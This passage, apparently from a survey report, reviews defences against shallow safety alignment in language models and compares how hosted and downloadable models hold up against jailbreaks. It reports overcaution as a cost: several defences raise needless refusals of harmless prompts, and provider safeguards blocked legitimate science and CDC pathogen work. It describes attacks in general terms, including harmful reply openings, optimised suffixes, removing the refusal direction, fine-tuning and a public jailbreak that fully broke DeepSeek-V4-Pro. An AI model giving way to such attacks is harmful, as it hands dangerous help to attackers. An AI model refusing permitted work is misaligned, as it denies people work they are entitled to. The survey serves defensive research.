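| Further training | Harmful passage inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Same, 100 tokens | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Same, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
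| Recovery from harmful passages anywhere | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training a model to recover from harmful openings only partly helped it recover from harmful passages later in the reply. Training on harmful passages anywhere in the reply largely closed that gap but gave no extra protection against openings, and on Gemma-2-9b-it it did worse than opening-only training at every opening length tested. With either method, about one in five 100-token openings still succeeded on Llama 2. Both methods trained on 50-token passages, whereas Qi and colleagues had varied the length up to 100, so the comparison may understate how well their version handles long openings.

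The new training also reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 34.5% to 2.5% and of PAIR from 7.5% to 1.0%. The paper compares the retrained model only with the original, so other further safety training might have produced some of the same improvement. More seriously, the paper reports no scores for usefulness or needless refusals. The training data included ordinary requests to protect usefulness, but these tests can't show whether that worked, because a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

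### Turning towards a harmless answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced DeepAlign in *Align in Depth*. It trains a model to move from a harmful opening to a harmless answer on a related subject, without refusing. They had a model rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with similar wording, then answer the harmless version. For example, a request for help breaking into a house might become a question about making one secure.

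DeepAlign trains on hidden states and not directly on the words of the reply. Its main loss is

L = −α · cos(h₁, s₁ − b₁) − β · cos(h₂, s₂ − b₂).

Here h is the hidden states of the model being trained when a harmless answer follows a harmful opening, and b is the original model's hidden states on the same text. The original model's hidden states on the harmless request and its answer are s, so the difference s − b points from a harmful context towards a safe one. The subscript 1 marks the last few tokens before the switch to the harmless answer, and 2 marks the answer itself. Another term keeps the hidden states for ordinary conversations close to the original ones. The training changes layers 21 to 30 of 32, so DeepAlign is meant to act deep in the network as well as deep in the reply.

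Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared it on Llama-3-8B with RA-LLM and with Circuit Breakers, which also retrains hidden states.

| Test | No defence | DeepAlign | Circuit Breakers | RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as a coding task | 89.8% | 0% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Request hidden in pieces and reassembled | 93.7% | 0% | 0% | 84.6% |
| GCG suffixes | 30.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 22.7% |
| FLRT, long optimised prompts | 94.6% | 6.0% | 81.0% | 84.6% |
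| SCAV, a change to hidden states | 66.9% | 7.9% | 59.2% | not tested |
| Harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | 11.9% | 10.1% | 53.7% | 26.2% |

RA-LLM did far worse here than in its developers' tests. Three of the four text attacks spread the harmful request over a long or elaborate prompt, which fits the earlier evidence that dropping tokens works mainly when the attack is a fragile addition to a plain request. RA-LLM's weak result on GCG suffixes is harder to explain. There is no RA-LLM figure for SCAV because RA-LLM acts on the prompt.

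In the coding attack, the reply can begin with a long neutral stretch, which in one example lasted about 187 tokens before the harmful content started. DeepAlign's success against this attack is evidence that the defence works beyond the start of the reply, although none of the six attacks simply fixed the model's opening words.

One experiment replaced the harmless answers with refusals and left the rest of the training unchanged. The coding attack still failed every time, but SCAV's success rate rose from 7.9% to 63.1% and FLRT's from 2% to 76% in a test on 100 requests. So the kind of response a model is trained towards may matter as much as where in the reply or the network the training applies. Refusals still seem easy to disable through a single direction in the hidden states, even when the training covers later tokens and higher layers. LED could share this weakness because it also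 trains a model towards refusals, although it uses other layers and a different loss.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran an adaptive test in which they modified FLRT to target particular layers, including the retrained ones. The modified attack succeeded on 2% to 7% of 100 requests on Llama 3 and 0% to 2% on Llama 2. This was a more serious attempt than the adaptive tests of RA-LLM, but they were testing their own defence and covered only one type of text attack. Their description of the SCAV test is unclear about whether they recalculated the change to the hidden states for the defended model.

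The defence lowered the AlpacaEval win rate only slightly, from 30.1% to 29.6%, and about 0.5% of replies contained nonsensical tokens. The team suggests that the direction s − b may not always correspond to a meaningful hidden state.

### Checking the reply as the model writes it

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues propose a defence that does not change the model's weights. Chat software marks the start of each reply with a few special tokens, called the assistant header. Safety training repeatedly has the model refuse right after this header, which they argue makes its judgement of harm easiest to read there. Their defence reinserts the header at intervals during the reply, on a separate branch of the text that the user never sees.

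In the simpler version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted header, and the program ends the reply if those tokens contain a refusal. The other version applies a linear classifier to the hidden state at the header. The classifier, trained on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, classified more than 99.5% of the validation examples correctly. The hidden state of the latest ordinary token was less informative, and became even less so as the reply got longer.

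After 500 harmful tokens, the simpler version stopped 79% to 94% of replies from Gemma-2-9B, depending on the benchmark. The classifier stopped 99.7% to 100%, and its rate stayed near 100% up to 2,500 tokens. On Claude Sonnet 4, whose hidden states outsiders can't read, the simpler version brought the refusal rate back above 95% after 500 tokens.

These results help explain what shallow training leaves out. On a DeepSeek model, the simpler version did poorly, but the classifier still caught nearly everything. The model's hidden states evidently differed between harmful and harmless replies, yet the model did not refuse. This matches the evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps.

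Checking every 25 tokens, the classifier also reduced the average success rate of four text attacks on Gemma from more than 50% to 2%. It still stopped more than 99% of replies with 100-token harmful openings after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful text.

Each check took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory. A separate guard model needed nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a 10,000-token reply. On the harmless prompts of XSTest, the classifier raised false alarms 0.4% of the time. The total rate of needless refusals is higher, because Gemma refuses 14% of those prompts by itself and the classifier doesn't reverse those refusals.

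A few harmful tokens can reach the user before the check stops a reply, and anyone who runs the model themselves can turn the check off. The four text attacks were standard attacks on the model, and results like these can change drastically once an attacker also targets the detector, as happened with HiddenDetect.

### Deciding before the reply begins

*ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, accepts that a short stretch of text determines the rest of the reply and has the model state its decision there. The model first assesses what the user wants, then writes the label "comply" or "refuse", and then writes the reply. The method targets conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent on their own.

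During reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward of 1 if its label for the last message is correct and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. A simple rule can calculate this reward without a judge model because the training conversations start from requests already labelled harmful or harmless. If the rule didn't require a reply, the model could learn to write "refuse" and stop.

| Model | Safe replies, average of five benchmarks | Safe replies to human-written attacks | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Harmless prompts refused, XSB |
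|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, but both trained models refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB, another test of exaggerated caution. Another version, which rewards the model according to a judge's rating of its reply, had similar drawbacks on Llama and smaller ones on Qwen.

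Asking the original Llama model to write an assessment and a label, without further training, raised the average share of safe replies only to 66.3%. The label was essential, because a version trained to write an assessment but no label did worse on the human-written attacks than the original model.

An attacker who controls the opening of the reply could also supply the decision label and so influence the safety of what follows. When the researchers overwrote the label, the reply became safer or less safe to match, although training made it somewhat safer even after a wrong label. The main tests replayed fixed conversations, so they did not cover attackers who adapt to the defence, which the paper lists as an open problem.

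#### Rewards for reasoning as well as answers

*SAVeR²*, from November 2026, applies reinforcement learning to models that write out their reasoning. Sun and colleagues give a reward for each harmful prompt,

R = R_assess + α₁R_harmless + α₂R_consistent + α₃R_useful.

The terms reward an explicit safety assessment, harmless content in both the reasoning and the answer, agreement between the two, and constructive advice alongside the refusal. A judge model scores each term, mostly using guidelines that another model wrote for that prompt. Before this stage, the model being trained learns from example replies to assess a request, refuse it and offer an alternative.

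Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics or programming. To limit this, Sun and colleagues compare the weight change that would improve safety, g_s, with the one that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, they replace g_s with

g̃_s = g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r.

This removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. For instance, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2), the corrected update is (0, 2). They report better safety and fewer needless refusals than rival methods on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, with no loss of general reasoning ability. The mathematical guarantee, however, covers only the first-order effect of each small step on the reasoning tasks sampled for training.

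The reward covers the whole reply but scores only text that the model wrote itself. Because the model rarely writes a harmful opening, it has few chances to learn to recover from one. Qi and colleagues identified the same problem in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Holding the first tokens in place

Qi and colleagues also designed a defence against fine-tuning that protects the opening of the reply instead of extending safety beyond it. They reasoned that if fine-tuning attacks work by changing the first few tokens, restricting those changes should block them. Their loss is

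L = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log [ π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), π is the model during fine-tuning and π_aligned is the model before it. With a very small β, this is nearly the same as ordinary fine-tuning. With a larger β, the pressure to raise a token's probability fades as that probability moves above its original value.

They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. If fine-tuning has already made a token ten times as probable as it was, the pressure to raise its probability further falls to about 2% of its ordinary strength at β = 2, but only to 89% at β = 0.1. The model can therefore still learn freely after the fifth token.

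The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning with each loss.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary loss | Llama-2-7B-Chat, constrained loss | Gemma-7B, ordinary loss | Gemma-7B, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers only after a secret trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
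| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The models still learned most harmless tasks nearly as well. The largest loss was in Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics problems, which reached 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

Tightly constraining the first five tokens blocked most of the damage, which is some of the best evidence that the opening matters as much as Qi and colleagues claim. The defence is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but someone who has the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. It also doesn't protect a model when an attacker has already set the opening of the reply.

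### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (August 2025) proposes the most direct remedy within the network, called head dropout. While the model trains on harmful requests and refusals, the method gives each attention head in every layer a 50% chance of being switched off and doubles the output of the remaining heads. Because the model can't rely on any particular head, it has to learn to refuse with many different combinations. All the heads stay on for ordinary requests.

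The training used the same 256 harmful instructions as the recovery training by Qi and colleagues, paired with each model's own responses. Afterwards, the rate of harmful replies rose much more slowly as the researchers disabled the attention heads that contributed most to refusal.

The training also improved resistance to text attacks. Four attacks that had succeeded against Llama-3-8B between 74% and 100% of the time succeeded at most 1.3% of the time afterwards. Qwen2-7B remained more vulnerable, with success rates of 21% for one version of AutoDAN and 8% for an improved suffix attack. The largest drop on seven tests of general ability was 2.5 percentage points. On a set of difficult harmless prompts, all four models' refusal rates stayed within about 2.5 points of their original levels, though three of the models had refused more than half of these prompts before the training.

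The main comparison is between the trained models and the originals, but a model trained on the same data without dropout would show how much of the improvement comes from spreading refusal over more heads. The disabling test also ranks heads by how strongly they contribute to the refusal direction, so if training shifted refusal to something this score doesn't capture, the test would overstate the model's robustness.

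### Training against disturbed hidden states

Latent adversarial training goes after the hidden states themselves. During training, a search looks for a small disturbance δ to the hidden states that makes the safe reply r least likely, and the weights then change to make that reply more likely despite the disturbance:

minimise over the weights: max −log π(r | x, δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε keeps the disturbance small. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* traces how the method developed. Casper and colleagues applied general disturbances, and Sheshadri and colleagues later used ones that steer the model towards a particular bad behaviour. Xhonneux and colleagues disturbed the input embeddings instead, and found that training on these continuous vectors also made models more resistant to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, which attack through text.

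Latent adversarial training doesn't protect against every change to the hidden states. Mishra and colleagues tested a model trained this way, and removing the refusal direction usually defeated its defences. Removing a whole direction may be a much larger change than the disturbances used in training, or a different kind of change.

### Whether one kind of depth brings the other

The table lists the access levels at which researchers have tested each defence.

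| Defence | What it tries to extend or protect | Access levels tested |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Safety later in the reply | Text; reply opening and sampling; weights |
| Training on harmful passages anywhere | Safety throughout the reply | Text; reply opening and later parts of the reply |
| DeepAlign | Safety later in the reply, through hidden states | Text; internal activations |
| Any-Depth Alignment | Checks throughout the reply | Text; reply opening; weights |
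| ShallowDefend | An explicit decision before the reply | Text; the decision itself, in a separate analysis |
| SAVeR² | Safety in the reasoning and the answer | Text |
| Constrained fine-tuning loss | The first five tokens | Weights |
| Head dropout | Refusal across more attention heads | Text; internal activations |
| Latent adversarial training | Resistance to disturbed hidden states | Text, for the embedding version; reply opening, one word only; internal activations |

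Latent adversarial training gives the clearest sign that defending the network's hidden states can also help protect the reply. The model that Mishra and colleagues tested was trained only against disturbances to its hidden states, yet it also resisted attacks that fixed the first word of its reply. One word is a very short opening, though, and recovery training looked almost perfect at 5 tokens but weakened at 100 and 500. Nobody seems to have tested a model with latent adversarial training on openings that long.

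In the other direction, no one has tested how a model trained on the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues would respond to a change in its hidden states. The closest evidence comes from models trained to give extended refusals, which mostly kept refusing after abliteration, but they had learned to refuse at greater length, not to recover from a harmful opening. In DeepAlign's experiment with refusals as the target, by contrast, training at later positions in the reply did little against SCAV unless the model learned to give harmless answers.

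Head dropout may teach a model to refuse with many more heads but still only in the first few words of its reply, because its training examples are ordinary responses to harmful requests, with no harmful openings. Prefilling the reply with a harmful opening would be an easy way to check. No one seems to have tested head dropout against the attention-head attack by Wu and colleagues either, although that attack targets the heads that the training is supposed to make less critical.

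## What the weakness means for hosted and downloadable models

The provider of a hosted model can screen requests and replies, and can suspend users who keep trying to get past the safeguards. Someone who downloads a model gets only the safeguards in its weights. The same shallow alignment can therefore matter much more in a downloadable model than in a hosted one.

### What providers add around a model

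GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, sorts current safeguards by where they act. Filtering the pretraining data and training the model to refuse act on the model, while monitoring and access control act on the service people use to reach it.

Much of the monitoring relies on classifiers, separate programs that label a request or a reply as harmful. An output classifier can make up for safety training that covers only the first words of a reply, because it can flag harmful text anywhere in the reply. But it can miss text that the attacker has told the model to encode or translate. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend in *AI Security Leaderboard* that providers also monitor the model's hidden states and private reasoning, which may reveal that the model is complying even when the reply is encoded.

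OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as the company's layers of defence. OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Anthropic offers an optional fallback that passes requests refused by Claude Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

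These layers also block legitimate work. With the fallback on, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the safeguards must have blocked more than a third of the questions. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

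A provider can also withdraw a model and repair it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the US government restricted it soon after because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic addressed the problem and restored access on July 1, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

Some providers let users write the start of a model's reply, which is called prefilling. Anthropic has disabled this on its recent models, but DeepSeek's official API still allowed it in May 2026. Some providers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, which lets an attacker change the weights indirectly. *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning could make GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all available only as hosted models, comply with harmful requests.

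### How four hosted systems compared

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a comparison of four companies' flagship models, which they tested through the companies' own interfaces. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500 by hand.

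The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination first had to work on at least half of a sample of 8 requests in a domain, then on half of another 24. Timm and colleagues tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and called one a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. A reply counted as a success only if automated judges found it compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed.

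| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating what a real attack would cost. The $14,000 figure, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists. The technical report doesn't support the announcement's claim that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The report required success in only one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok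 4.5 in biology.

The difference between the two pairs of models is too large to be chance, but the zeros don't rule out working jailbreaks. Finding none in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

The automated judges also tended to undercount jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues checked them against 600 replies labelled by people, the judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. If those rates held throughout, an attack would have needed to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so one that worked on 90% could have gone uncounted against any of the four models. Timm and colleagues argue that such errors don't change the ranking, which seems right given the size of the gap.

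The most important limit of the study by Timm and colleagues is that it left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies, because running such searches at this scale would have been too expensive. They note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Nasr and colleagues used them to defeat defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted a wide range of fixed attacks, which is a real achievement, but this doesn't show that they would resist a determined attacker.

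SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, got a less favourable result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. This doesn't conflict with FAR.AI's finding, because an attack that got harmful answers to a third of the requests would fall far short of FAR.AI's bar for a universal jailbreak.

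All these results also go out of date quickly. The companies have released newer models since July, and a hosted system's behaviour can change without a new release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of harmless biology prompts at first and about 57% in early November.

### Newer figures, counted per attempt

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs safety tests and public jailbreaking competitions, includes figures for models released in November 2026. It gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical or biological weapons gets past a model's safeguards. An attempt may be one message or several.

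| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries against GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests may never work however often the attacker repeats them. The calculation still shows why suspending accounts matters, because 50 such attempts give a provider many chances to notice the attacker.

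In Gray Swan's competition of November 16 to 27, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants could adjust their attacks after each reply, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were fixed. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, so the average rate is a poor measure of what the most skilled attackers can do.

Gray Swan's rates and FAR.AI's counts can't be compared directly, because a model could have no universal jailbreak and still fail on 2% of attempts, each with a different prompt. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* states that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

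### The same model with its classifiers switched off

FAR.AI and Gray Swan tested whole systems. When an attack on a hosted system fails, an outsider usually can't tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the attack, so these results don't show whether the model's own safety training is shallow.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is unusually informative because OpenAI gave the testers several versions of one model with different safeguards. One benchmark tests whether an AI agent will help evade the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. The system refused every request with all the production safeguards on, but an early version of the model refused only 2.1% with the biological classifiers off.

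SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. A tester with access only to the production system would have recorded a 100% refusal rate both before and after the update. SecureBio points out that the model's own refusals still matter because attackers might bypass the classifiers and a provider may turn them off for trusted customers.

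In this test, refusals were missing altogether, which is a different fault from refusals that govern only the first words of a reply. The updated version's perfect score does not show that its safety training is deep, because the models that Qi and colleagues studied also refused nearly all plain requests. To measure output depth, testers would need to switch off the classifiers and set the opening words of the reply themselves.

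Many hosted systems appear to depend heavily on safeguards outside the model. *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, by LatchBio, which produces biology benchmarks for AI agents, concludes that refusals in most of the models it examined come overwhelmingly from separate moderation. It identifies Grok 4.6 as an exception because the model itself refuses. xAI, which develops Grok, reports that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% both at refusing hazardous tasks and at completing routine ones. FAR.AI tested the earlier Grok 4.5, so its result may not apply to Grok 4.6.

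### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is available as a hosted service and as a download. In tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, it scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. It was much further behind on a cybersecurity test, where it scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

For FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the model's safeguards in May 2026 through DeepSeek's own interface. The model refused every harmful request they made plainly. They then tried three attacks that needed no advanced expertise, on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

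| What the attack could touch | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | about 15 minutes | 100% |
| The user's message and the system message | about 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Both messages and the opening of the reply | about 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Success rates in individual domains ranged from 98% to 100%. The 15-minute attack was a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so it complied without becoming incoherent.

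The prefilling result is consistent with shallow alignment, but the attack on the user's message alone worked just as well, so closing the prefilling interface would have done little to protect this model. A provider could still put a classifier in front of the hosted version, but DeepSeek can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

### When only the weights count

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the classifiers, even if the developer publishes a guard model alongside it. Nobody watches for repeated jailbreak attempts or suspends accounts.

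The only remaining defences are those in the weights, which the user can also change. Making the opening of a reply safer, or moving refusal to other layers, helps against a user who does so only if the change also survives further training. Hossain and colleagues found that every model they tested was vulnerable to at least one form of tampering.

One way to build a lasting safeguard is to make refusal harder to remove. The models retrained to give extended refusals came closest to this, since they mostly kept refusing after the refusal direction was removed, but that test didn't cover fine-tuning.

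The alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Developers can filter it from the pretraining data. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of July 2026* describes a newer method, Gradient Routed Auxiliary Modules, which trains a separate module for each sensitive field to absorb that knowledge during pretraining. The developer can then choose which modules to delete based on how the model will be used. For example, a company could keep the virology module in a hosted version for approved researchers and remove it from the downloadable version.

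If the model lacks the knowledge needed to answer, neither output depth nor network depth matters much. An agreeable opening or a disabled attention head can stop the model from refusing, but can't supply the missing knowledge. Suppressing knowledge after training is much less secure, because fine-tuning can bring it back, as Che and colleagues found.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model also has limits as a safeguard. An attacker can train the model on the missing material, or paste relevant documents into the prompt and have the model reason about them. The same facts are often useful in medicine and defensive research, so removing them makes the model worse for honest users. Some kinds of misuse, such as writing fraudulent messages, rely on general skills that a developer could not remove without ruining the model.
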